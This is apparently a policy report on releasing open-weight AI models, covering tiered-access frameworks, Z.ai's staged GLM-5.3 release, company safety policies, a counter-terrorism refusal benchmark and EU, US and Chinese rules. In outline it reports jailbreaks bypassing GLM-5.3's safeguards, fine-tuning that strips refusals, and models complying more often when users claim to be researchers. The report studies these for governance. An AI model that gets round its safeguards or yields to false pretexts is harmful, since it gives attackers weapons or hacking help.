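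Another fix is to assess what would happen if every developer followed the same release rule, instead of assessing a single release. Under Moonshot's rule, open-weight models would never lead closed ones, but they would keep getting more dangerous as long as closed models did. The rule would give defenders some months at each step, but it wouldn't limit the total risk. Whether that is good enough depends on how much of the repair work defenders finish before the next model arrives.

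## The case for deciding each release by its measured risk

Some writers want developers to choose among several degrees of access for each model, instead of only between open and closed. Developers would widen access only when there is evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable.

Two open-weight models from the summer of 2026, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, show why evidence about each model matters. A release rule based on general capability would have treated them alike, because both scored 60 points on a general capability index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. But *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, which tests attempts to exploit hardened software, while K3 scored 32.2%.

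### Between a closed service and a public download

Tse and colleagues, in a November 2026 framework for Concordia AI and Z.ai, say the decision is often which channel to use rather than whether to release a model at all. In the most restricted arrangement, the developer hosts the model and admits only vetted researchers, auditors or security partners. A general API reaches more people. *Beyond the Binary*, a report from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, also recommends sandboxes, where researchers can experiment with a model without getting its raw weights. A controlled download goes further by giving approved users the weights. *Beyond the Binary* compares this to UK Biobank and the genetics database dbGaP, which share sensitive data only with vetted researchers and expect them to keep it secure.

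Controlled downloads give less protection than their position between closed and open release suggests. Once approved users have the weights, the developer depends on their honesty and computer security, and a single leak has much the same effect as publishing them.

### What the framework measures

The framework applies only to open-weight models whose dangerous capabilities approach or match those of frontier models, so it excludes most open releases. For the rest, Tse and colleagues assess four dimensions.

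- Deployment environment is where and how people run the model, including the laws and oversight that apply there. With open weights this could be a hospital or somebody's private project.
- Threat source covers whoever or whatever could cause harm. Accidents and faults in the model count as well as attackers.
- Enabling capability is what the model could contribute to a particular harm without additional safeguards. The most important capabilities are bottlenecks, whose absence would stop the attack.
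- Societal resilience is how well a society can withstand the harm and recover. Better network defences improve it, and so do checks by companies that make DNA to order.

The first three dimensions determine how much risk a release creates, and resilience determines how much of that risk a society can absorb. A model crosses the threshold when it creates more risk than that. So a model that is too dangerous to publish today might be acceptable in a year if defences improve. Open weights can help improve them. Axios reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models, after guardrails had prevented American frontier models from helping.

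The framework assesses the threat source by sorting people into four tiers. Ordinary users run the model with existing software and rely on bypasses that others have published. Skilled developers can modify a model on a single machine with public tools. Professional teams can retrain it fully and build larger systems around it. Well-resourced actors have expertise, data and computing power comparable to those of the model's developer. A closed service can exclude some of these people, but a public download is available to all of them. Assessing each tier in isolation would underestimate the risk, because professional teams can pass models with their safeguards removed on to ordinary users.

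This is one reason the framework sets lower capability thresholds for open weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a society can tolerate ten successful attacks a year that use a given model, and that a closed service's safeguards stop 80% of the attacks the model would otherwise make possible. A closed model that could enable fifty attacks a year would just pass. An open-weight model would pass only if it could enable no more than ten, because nothing reliably stops attacks that use it. Tse and colleagues admit that the difference is less clear in practice, since customers can sometimes override a hosted model's safeguards by fine-tuning it. If fine-tuning meant the safeguards stopped only 60% of attacks, the closed model's limit would fall to twenty-five.

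Assessors also have to measure capability differently for open-weight models. They can test a closed model as customers will use it, with its refusals and monitoring in place. For an open-weight model, they have to estimate the greatest capability a well-resourced actor could get from the weights by training them further. That estimate is more uncertain, and under the framework, developers should account for this uncertainty in release decisions.

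The result of the assessment places the model in one of three zones.

| Zone | Level of risk | Release decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even for stripped or maliciously altered copies | Publish the weights with documentation, and watch for reports of problems |
| Yellow | Tolerable only if the developer and hosting platforms take extra measures | Restrict or stage the release, for example through vetted access or an API while the decision on weights is pending |
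| Red | Unacceptable, because the model has crossed a red line in a field such as cyberattack or biological threats | Suspend or postpone the release and evaluate the model again |

The green zone's condition is demanding because a developer has to be comfortable with both the model it publishes and what people will do to it. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, the developer can only help others limit the damage. Developers should also periodically review whether successive releases have together changed where the threshold belongs, which partly addresses the problem of small increases in risk adding up.

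### How Z.ai staged GLM-5.3

Tse and colleagues give GLM-5.3 as their example of a staged release. In their account, vetted security partners evaluated the model in controlled settings, wider access and the API followed, and Z.ai published the weights once it had finished its safety evaluations. They cite Z.ai's own announcement of 14 August 2026, made two weeks before the weights came out, so it is better evidence of Z.ai's plan than of how Z.ai carried it out.

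The partners included Tsinghua and Nankai universities, Tencent's Xuanwu Lab and security firms such as Qi An Xin and Venustech, according to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026), which uses Z.ai's Chinese name. They used the model to search real software and confirmed 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, including some in Android, Windows and macOS. Of these, 1,097 were of medium or high severity (news.baeke.info, 2026). Z.ai had disclosed 53 of the flaws at that point and kept the rest under embargo. These results show that GLM-5.3 was very good at finding flaws, but not whether its safeguards would have stopped a malicious user from using the model to find them.

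*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) lists safeguards that Z.ai added, with systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Of these safeguards, only the training is part of the weights.

The stages were also less separate than the framework's summary suggests. At launch, subscribers to Z.ai's coding service could use GLM-5.3, according to SiliconANGLE, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists the cheapest subscription at $18 a month. The security partners had tried the model before then, and Z.ai planned to reserve the model's most sensitive functions for verified users. But the two-week evaluation delayed only the release of the weights, and the general public could use the model through Z.ai's service before the evaluation ended.

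Z.ai announced the release of GLM-5.3's weights on 28 August, according to *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The licence requires a security review only from organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model as a service, so it exempts smaller inference providers and anyone running a private copy. Even a stricter licence might not have achieved much. *Beyond the Binary* mentions allegations that people in China used Meta's open-weight models for military purposes although Meta's licence forbade it.

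There is no public sign that Z.ai held back any of GLM-5.3's hacking ability from the downloadable version. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, advertises the best score on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, and says that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". The card shows 410,074 downloads in a month but gives no results from the safety evaluation.

Axios reports that Z.ai specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities, so some of that capability came from a much earlier choice. Tse and colleagues themselves recommend acting before a model learns a dangerous skill, as Moonshot did to some extent with the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, but Z.ai's staging began only after its own model had learned the skill.

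Still, a Concordia AI researcher quoted in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* thought the delay was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as its reason for holding back open weights. Concordia AI later wrote the framework with Z.ai, so the researcher's assessment is not entirely independent.

### A stricter version

*Beyond the Binary* dates from July 2025 but was not posted as a paper until February 2026. It too would leave most models open. It would reserve verified downloads for models that exceed a safety threshold but have clear scientific value, and a model that nobody can release safely "must not be released at all".

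Tse and colleagues' framework allows a yellow-zone release if mitigation makes the risk tolerable. *Beyond the Binary* sets a heavier burden of proof, requiring credible evidence of safety before access widens. By that standard, Z.ai would have had to show that GLM-5.3 was safe to publish, and it has made little evidence of this public.

The two proposals also differ on who should set the thresholds. The framework leaves most of the work to developers. *Beyond the Binary* suggests that government AI safety institutes do it with specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. It acknowledges that the institutes have different priorities and would need to coordinate across borders.

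### Thresholds without numbers

Neither proposal defines exactly how much risk is too much. Tse and colleagues recommend a "holistic judgment" across the four dimensions instead of a separate test for each, and take their red lines from a companion framework. Two careful assessors could choose different zones from the same evidence.

In biology, for example, regulators might set very different thresholds depending on which of two reports they had read. *Beyond the Binary* compares these reports, one by the US National Academies and the other by the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Both found that AI could not yet create biological weapons without considerable human expertise. But the National Academies concentrated on specialised design tools and saw little immediate danger, while RAND examined general language models and warned that they were rapidly approaching expert performance.

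Resilience is probably the hardest dimension to judge. The framework refers to the society that receives the model, but a public download has no single recipient. A large bank may be able to cope with a release that a small hospital can't. It is unclear whether the threshold should protect the average organisation or the weakest.

Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be chance. Anthropic gave its model only to trusted defenders, while Z.ai published its model after two weeks. The framework could perhaps justify both decisions, because Anthropic's came about four months earlier and defenders had used the time. But a framework that can justify opposite decisions about similar models gives the developer a lot of freedom.

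Supporters can reply that a rule to publish everything or nothing also depends on a judgement, either that no capability is too dangerous or that the benefits never justify the risk. A case-by-case judgement can at least be open to challenge. *Beyond the Binary* recommends the UK AI Security Institute's safety cases, in which a developer makes a precise claim about safety, gives the evidence and explains how the evidence supports the claim. Critics could then challenge a particular step in the argument. This is a good answer, but it works only if the developer lets outsiders see the safety case.

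### The developer as judge

Z.ai trained GLM-5.3, arranged its evaluation and decided when the weights were ready. It then helped write the framework that presents the release as an example. Z.ai may have done all this conscientiously, but it also had a business reason to publish.

The most informative outside tests came after the release. CAISI published its assessment on 17 September, twenty days after the weights came out. On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, and *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) notes the substantial commercial interests in this dispute,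 which are a reason for someone else to repeat the tests. But Z.ai could have run similar tests in August and published the results before releasing the weights.

The framework might not have called for an outside audit of GLM-5.3. It recommends one for releases that exceed the best closed models, but only standardised tests and shared guidance for releases that match them. GLM-5.3 was slightly ahead of the leading closed models on CyberGym and well behind them on ExploitBench, so Z.ai could have argued that only the tests and guidance applied. The framework does recommend that developers test deliberately altered copies of a model before any release it covers, and Z.ai's model card reports no such test.

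A staged release could let outside testers examine a model while the developer can still change its plans, but two weeks may be too short. CAISI finished its assessment of the previous model, GLM-5.2, on 8 July, twenty-two days after release. At that pace, it would have missed GLM-5.3's two-week deadline by eight days even if it had received the weights at launch. A delay of four or five weeks, with early access for testers, would have been more useful.

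Letting outsiders decide raises a different worry, that a few companies or governments would control who gets to use powerful AI. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, quoted in *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk*, thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent this concentration of power. Verified access helps established laboratories more than volunteers who maintain old software. *Beyond the Binary* acknowledges that strict tiers might eventually leave most of the world without the strongest models, but expresses hope that better tracing and watermarking will let more people in.

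### What a delay can buy

OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models that are best at hacking. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this permanent arrangement with Z.ai's temporary one. If every staged release ends with public weights, staging only delays when the developer loses control of the model.

Postponement can still be useful if defenders use the time. Fasano and colleagues say that trusted defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview before models of similar ability became widely available. GLM-5.3's partners also found many, but 2,383 flaws were still under embargo at launch, and maintainers are unlikely to have fixed most of them within two weeks. Anyone who downloaded the weights at the end of August could have used the model to look for the same flaws. Z.ai's offer to scan open-source projects for their maintainers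 may help in the longer run.

Staging also lets a developer withhold the weights if it discovers a serious problem while serving the model through an API. This protects people only if a bad result would actually stop the release. Z.ai announced the length of the delay at the start and published the weights on schedule. The tests may have gone well, but without the results outsiders can't tell what would have made the company change its plan.

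## How far do developers' release rules differ?

Developers can differ in their written promises, in what they test and publish, and in how their models respond to harmful requests. A company that does well on one may do badly on another. At the end of 2025, most large American developers had a published safety policy, while the four leading Chinese developers were missing from the standard list of such policies. Yet some of the models ranked safest in a 2026 test came from companies also missing from that list.

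### Written safety policies

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023 and tracks published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish a framework, and four more joined them later. METR had counted twelve published frameworks by December 2025, so at least eight of the twenty companies had not published one.

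METR looks for nine elements in each policy:

1. thresholds for dangerous capabilities
2. protection of the weights against theft
3. safeguards on deployed models
4. conditions for halting a deployment
5. conditions for halting development
6. tests that try to draw out everything a model can do
7. a timetable for testing
8. oversight from inside or outside the company
9. a process for updating the policy

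All twelve policies include safeguards, oversight and updates. The commitment to thorough testing is the rarest, appearing in seven.

The table shows how many elements each policy contained in December 2025. The last column focuses on weapons, where the policies are easiest to compare. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

| Developer | Elements, out of nine | Dangers covered | What triggers stronger safeguards |
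|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research | Significant help to people with basic technical training in making and using CBRN weapons |
| OpenAI | 9 | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Help that lets novices create known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools of 2021 |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, misalignment | Extra harm on a severe scale from actors with low to medium resources, compared with a world without generative AI |
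| Meta | 9 | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | The degree to which AI would "uniquely enable" a potentially catastrophic attack |
| Microsoft | 9 | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, advanced autonomy | Meaningful help to a science graduate with a known weapon, or to an expert with a new one |
| Amazon | 8 | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research | A capability that could cause severe risks to public safety |
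| xAI | 6 | Malicious use (including CBRN and cyber weapons), loss of control | Scores on quantitative benchmarks |
| Nvidia | 5 | Cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, persuasion, large-scale discrimination | No capability threshold; the risk category depends on capability, intended use and autonomy |
| Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai | No policy listed | | |

The count records only whether a policy mentions something, so a company can score nine without doing those things well. It does show that the written rules differ most between companies that have a policy and companies that don't. All five developers in the last row publish open weights. Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI do too, so a good deal of open release happens at companies with a framework.

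Those frameworks don't fit open release well. None of METR's nine elements is specifically about open weights. One element is protecting weights against theft, which eleven of the twelve companies, including Meta and Nvidia, promise to do. This makes sense for a model that the company intends to keep closed, but theft is no longer a concern once the weights are published.

In late 2026, two of the five developers in the last row, Moonshot and Z.ai, wrote rules with open weights in mind. Moonshot's rules limit hacking ability, and Z.ai's use the three-zone framework. Both had already released very capable models by then, but their rules are more explicit about open weights than METR's list.

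### The baseline behind a threshold

Several of the thresholds refer to people with much the same background. Anthropic gives an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as an example of a basic technical background, Microsoft's medium-skilled actor has a similar education, and OpenAI's "novice" is anyone with a basic relevant background. The companies differ more in what they compare the model with.

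Suppose that one developer publishes a model that gives novices real help with a biological weapon, and then a second developer finishes an equally helpful model. OpenAI compares models with the tools available in 2021, so both would cross its threshold. Google DeepMind's baseline, a world without generative AI, leads to the same result. If the baseline included every model already available, the second model would provide no additional help and might need no extra safeguards.

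Meta's phrase "uniquely enable" could mean that AI enables something no other kind of tool does, or that the model being assessed enables something no existing model does. On the second reading, Meta's threshold would loosen each time another developer released a dangerous model.

A fixed baseline partly addresses the problem of small increases adding up, because each new model is judged on the total increase since 2021. The drawback is that a company may have to withhold a model even when people can already download an equivalent one.

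### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, three of the stricter companies, had already addressed that complaint in their policies. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a 2025 post on the blog AI Lab Watch, quotes clauses that let each company relax its safeguards if competitors fail to match them. xAI had no such clause.

The developers set different conditions for adopting or relaxing safeguards. Before relaxing its own, OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that another developer had released a highly capable model without comparable safeguards. It would then have to judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it, and stay more protective than the other developer. Anthropic said it might lower its requirements because its own contribution to the risk would be small, but it would also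 acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind described its measures as recommendations for the whole industry and said that adopting them might depend on whether others did.

This applies marginal-risk reasoning to a company's own safeguards. A permissive release therefore does more than put one capable model into circulation, because it can also give stricter companies a reason to weaken the safeguards on their own models. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the other developer would limit this only a little if that developer had published its weights, since people can run private copies without any filters or monitoring.

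The clauses are still defensible, because it is hard to justify a safeguard that burdens legitimate users but prevents no harm because attackers have switched to other models. The post cites no case in which a company had used its clause, and the wording dates from 2025. But companies with strict rules have reserved the right to loosen them, so those rules may not last.

### What the policies leave out

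International standards record much of what makers of aircraft and medical devices have learned from decades of managing dangerous products. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and partner organisations, compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta with standards such as ISO 31000, on general risk management, and ISO 14971, on medical devices.

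Risk managers usually combine a harm's severity with its likelihood, but the AI companies mostly rely on capability thresholds. Ziosi and colleagues found that the companies' frameworks often don't explicitly state what "risk" means, why a threshold is set at a given level, or how a test result translates into severity and likelihood.

Capability thresholds don't measure how likely someone is to misuse a model, which matters a great deal for open weights. Two identical models fall on the same side of any capability threshold, even if one is available only to verified users and the other is free to download. A developer can take the different likelihood of misuse into account when choosing safeguards, but then the decision rests on a judgement that is not set out in the published threshold.

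The gaps are also organisational. The standards make top management ultimately responsible and assign oversight to a separate body. The companies assign these roles differently, sometimes to one officer and sometimes to a committee, and most say little about whether the people responsible will have enough staff and money. They also differ on when to bring in outside experts and how much of a role to give them.

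The standards would not be a good replacement in their current form. They predate general-purpose AI, and ISO reviews its standards only every five years. They also rarely call for outside stress-testing, which some of the companies mention. Ziosi and colleagues want to combine the standards with the companies' own rules.

Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, are much harsher. They examined the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI and found that none stated how much risk the company would accept after applying its safeguards, or described a process for estimating that risk. They contrast this with NASA, which often publishes its estimates of the risk of catastrophic failure and the thresholds at which it would stop. They also object that several companies treat a model's test results as the limit of its ability,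 when later fine-tuning could bring out more. This objection is stronger for open-weight models, because anyone can fine-tune them.

The three wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and think that building superintelligence would most likely end in disaster, so they would be hard to satisfy. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had also replaced the versions in question by December 2025. But Ziosi and colleagues, who do not start from a prediction of disaster, also recommend that companies assess the remaining risk and explain how they weigh it against the benefits.

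### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) agreed to a partly common set of rules when they signed what the White House called an accord on "super intelligence". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain that the term is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Microsoft and Amazon attended but did not sign, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, who also relays reports that Meta's chief executive wrote the draft.

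The signatories accepted four layers of control, which the Chinese state broadcaster described in 央视新闻's *多家美科技企业签署人工智能安全自律协议* (2026). Each company is to:

- set up internal controls, including ones that stop models breaking into computer systems in ways nobody intended
- give an internal team the job of running those controls and fixing problems
- bring in an independent outside auditor
- have an independent committee of its board check that the company fixes what the others find

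The companies are also to watch for dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and to meet regularly to work out standards.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it contains no penalties. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, quote a line that allows for the steps to become law "over time". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, treats the accord as a decision to stay with self-regulation.

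Deadlines followed in December. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each company agreed to form its safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a first board review by the same date. The auditors have no deadline for finishing. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the deadlines binding but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. Stan calls the pledges voluntary, which seems more accurate, since missing a deadline has no known consequence.

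If the six companies follow through, the accord will lead them to supervise themselves in more similar ways, but it may do little to align their release decisions. Each company sets its own internal standards, and the reported terms do not specify a capability level at which a model must stay closed. The terms also have no separate provisions for open weights, although Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI have all published some. An auditor could check that OpenAI's filters work on its own service, but a private copy of gpt-oss would have no filters to check.

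The accord's bigger limit is that no Chinese or European developer signed it, so it leaves out all five companies with no framework on METR's list. At most twelve of twenty companies had kept the Seoul promise by the end of 2025, which is also a reason to wait for the auditors' reports before giving the accord much credit.

A second pledge, the Dumfries House Principles, came out in Britain in early December. LaCasse names Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft among the signatories. The ten principles include building models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and keeping humans in control. It is unclear whether the principles are binding, and they are so general that almost any release could satisfy them.

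### What developers disclose

A company can have a careful policy but publish little about how it applied it to a particular model. To check this for open weights, Casper and colleagues looked at the ten organisations with the most downloads on Hugging Face that had released a general-purpose model in 2025. They searched the documentation of each organisation's most popular model for five safeguards suited to open weights: filtering the training data for safety, training the model to resist tampering, testing altered copies, releasing in stages, and tracing copies after release.

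Six of the ten reported something about training data. Only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing altered copies. None of the ten mentioned the other three safeguards. Reporting was no better for image and video models often used for deepfakes. Among those, only FLUX and Alibaba's Wan came with any mention of filtering for safety.

The table combines these findings with the AI Lab Watch post's review of what closed developers disclosed about biological safeguards in 2025, and with two open-weight releases from later in 2026.

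| Model | Weights | What the developer published about safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (2025) | Closed | Outline of its filters, with decent evidence that they were robust |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025) | Closed | Similar to Anthropic, though somewhat less |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (2025) | Closed | Almost nothing on how its safeguards worked |
| xAI's Grok 4 (2025) | Closed | A mention of filters, with no account of how good they were |
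| OpenAI's gpt-oss (2025) | Open | A paragraph on data, and a separate paper on altered copies |
| Microsoft's Phi-4 and Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano (2025) | Open | A paragraph on data |
| Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3 (2025) | Open | One to three sentences on data |
| DeepSeek's R1 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5 (2025) | Open | None of the five safeguards |
| Z.ai's GLM-5.3 (2026) | Open | Hacking scores, but no results from its safety evaluation |
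| Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro (2026) | Open | Removal of hacking material from the data, and results from an in-house hacking test |

Having a framework did not guarantee fuller disclosure. Google's framework has all nine of METR's elements and Alibaba had no framework on METR's list, yet both companies disclosed similarly little about the safety filtering of their open models. Google might reply that a framework requires the most when a model approaches a dangerous threshold, and that Gemma 3 was far from one. That would be a fair reason for doing less, but Google could let outsiders check it by publishing the test results in a short note.

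Casper and colleagues stress that developers may have used safeguards they didn't report. They measured how much companies reported and did not judge whether the safeguards worked. Some paragraphs they counted under training data describe later safety training, which protects open-weight models less than keeping hazardous material out from the start. Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia also publish separate filter models, which fall outside the five categories because users can leave them off.

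In July 2026, Hadley, of Tech Against Terrorism, wrote that no developer of a major open-weight release had, to Hadley's knowledge, published an attempt to remove the model's refusals. OpenAI had come fairly close a year earlier with its worst-case tests of gpt-oss, but those mainly examined how dangerous an altered copy could become, which is slightly different from how hard the refusals are to remove.

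Closed developers also disclosed very different amounts about how well they protect their model weights from theft. If a thief publishes stolen weights, the model becomes open-weight without any review. According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Anthropic claimed protection against organised criminals but excluded some insiders, an exception it added shortly before the standard came into force. OpenAI did not say which kinds of attacker it could keep out. xAI claimed to be secure against attackers who did not work for a state, which the post describes as very implausible. Google DeepMind's claim was credible but modest, and that level of security is inadequate, according to the post, for models that might help with biological weapons.

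### How models answer terrorism questions

Testing models with harmful requests gives more direct evidence than reading policies and documents. In a 2026 pilot of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, Tech Against Terrorism put questions to 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, and graded nearly 2,500 answers. The questions covered 26 of the 152 kinds of terrorist misuse the organisation had identified. Each question was a single text request, with no follow-up or attempt to get round a refusal.

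The models refused outright in 57% of cases. Another 15% of answers opened with a refusal or warning but then supplied the content anyway, so counting these as refusals would have made the models look safer than they were. About a third of all answers were more useful than a normal web search to someone building a weapon or preparing a mass killing.

The testers also varied the stated purpose while keeping the technical content the same. Models complied 17% of the time when the user announced a harmful aim and 42% of the time when the user claimed to be doing research. Anyone planning an attack can claim to be a researcher, so the higher figure is probably the better estimate of how often models would comply with a slightly careful attacker.

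Refusal rates varied by subject. Models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about operational security (how to avoid detection) and about planning or running operations with autonomous AI. Developers seem to have trained their models to refuse the most obvious questions.

To see whether the answers added anything, the testers ran equivalent web searches automatically, gathered what a competent person could find in a comparable time, and graded how much further the answers went. Fifteen of the 27 models produced at least one answer about explosives or CBRN weapons that went beyond the public material. Nine gave technically accurate operational content. This comparison is better than those behind most claims about uplift, but the count of fifteen does not distinguish models that gave one such answer from models that gave them regularly.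 The testers also graded only the text, and did not measure whether people with the answers got any further than people with a search engine.

Anthropic's closed Claude and the open-weight Falcon3, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, with China's MiniMax close behind. Openness did not predict refusal. Neither did a published framework, at least at the top of the ranking, since the developers of Falcon3 and MiniMax are both absent from METR's list. (A high rank need not reflect good safety training alone. A model that knows little about weapons gives little help even when it tries.)

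The openness result arose because any developer can train a model to refuse before publishing it, and the pilot mostly tested models as their developers had left them. The two exceptions were stripped models, which complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If every model received the same number of requests and the pilot's averages included those two, the other 25 refused about 61% of the time.

The pilot is too small to support fine distinctions between models. If its 2,500 answers were spread evenly, each model gave about 92. With that many answers, a 57% refusal rate has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, so models near each other in the ranking may not differ. Four closed models are also far too few to represent closed models in general. Tech Against Terrorism has an interest in the result, because it campaigns for specialists like itself to build such tests. On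 the other hand, single questions were an easy test, and a persistent user would probably have got more out of the models.

### Tests of single models

Government testers have examined fewer models in more depth, mostly testing their hacking ability. The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, when it was available only through Moonshot's own service. In a simulated 32-step attack, it reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American systems averaged 28.5. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits.

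GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro were similarly willing in their own government tests, although GLM-5.2 usually refused openly malicious requests. That fits the pilot's finding that a stated purpose matters more than the content of a request. The gap between developers also appears to depend on the subject. On terrorism, some open-weight models refused about as well as the best closed one. On exploits, several leading Chinese models almost never refused unless the user admitted to bad intentions, whereas Anthropic guards Mythos 5 closely.

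Some of that gap is a deliberate choice. Security staff need working exploits to test their own systems, and a model that refused all requests for exploits could not help them do this. Anthropic handles this by deciding who gets access, which a company that publishes the weights cannot do. Moonshot could have trained K3.1 Pro to refuse more, but that would have frustrated defenders and might have stopped attackers with private copies only briefly.

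The difference in rules therefore most clearly affects access to hacking capabilities, since anyone can download K3.1 Pro but not the comparably skilled Mythos 5. The effect is less clear in biology. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all said that their strongest models might help extremists make biological weapons and that they had added safeguards. The documentation for DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5 reported no tests of altered copies, so outsiders could not judge from it how much help a modified version could offer.

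## Do laws and government reviews cover open weights?

Company policies are voluntary, and several developers have reserved the right to loosen theirs, so only the law could hold all developers to the same minimum standard. By December 2026, the European Union, California and China had binding rules for some AI models, and the US federal government ran a voluntary review. To be effective for open weights, a rule has to apply before publication and cover developers that release weights without running an online service.

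| Regime | Whom it binds | Duties before release | Open weights | Enforcer | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU | Documentation; testing and risk reduction for the most advanced models | Partly exempt, except the most advanced models | European Commission's AI Office | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing | Published risk framework and report | No exemption | State attorney general | In force since 1 January 2026 |
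| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of similar models | Published risk framework | No exemption | State attorney general, with a new oversight office | Due to apply from 1 January 2027 |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Nobody | Up to 30 days' government access, if the developer agrees | Left out in practice | None | In operation |
| China's rules on generative AI services | Companies serving the public in China | Security assessment and filing | Cover the service, not the weights | Cyberspace Administration of China | In force |
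| China's export catalogue | Exporters of listed technologies | Official permission for restricted technologies | Possibly covered | Ministry of Commerce | Draft |

### The EU's exemption and where it stops

The AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model (one that can do many tasks) on the European market. Under its preamble, offering a model for direct download is one way to place it on the market. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists what every provider must do: document its model for the authorities and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of its training content.

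Models under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the documentation duties but not from the other two. The Commission reads this exemption narrowly. According to LexBlog, its guidelines require a licence that lets anyone obtain the model for free, use it for any purpose, modify it and share it, although the developer may still verify users for safety. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* adds that the developer can't make money from the model, and that the guidelines are not binding but form the basis for enforcement. Kimi K3 probably fails these conditions. Under its licence, companies that sell access to models and have more than $20 million in annual revenue must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using it commercially, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*.

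No exemption applies to a model with "systemic risk", meaning one that could cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the Commission can designate others. A common rule of thumb for training is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters in use × fragments of text

A hypothetical model that uses 50 billion parameters at a time and trains on 30 trillion fragments of text would need about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. Training it on twice as much text would take 1.8 × 10^25 operations, well over the threshold. So a developer that trains efficiently could publish a dangerous model without triggering the presumption, and the Commission would have to notice the model and designate it.

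Providers of systemic-risk models have to evaluate them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The risks include chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show compliance, sets out these duties in more detail. Its safety and security chapter focuses on assessing models before they reach the market and monitoring them afterwards, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

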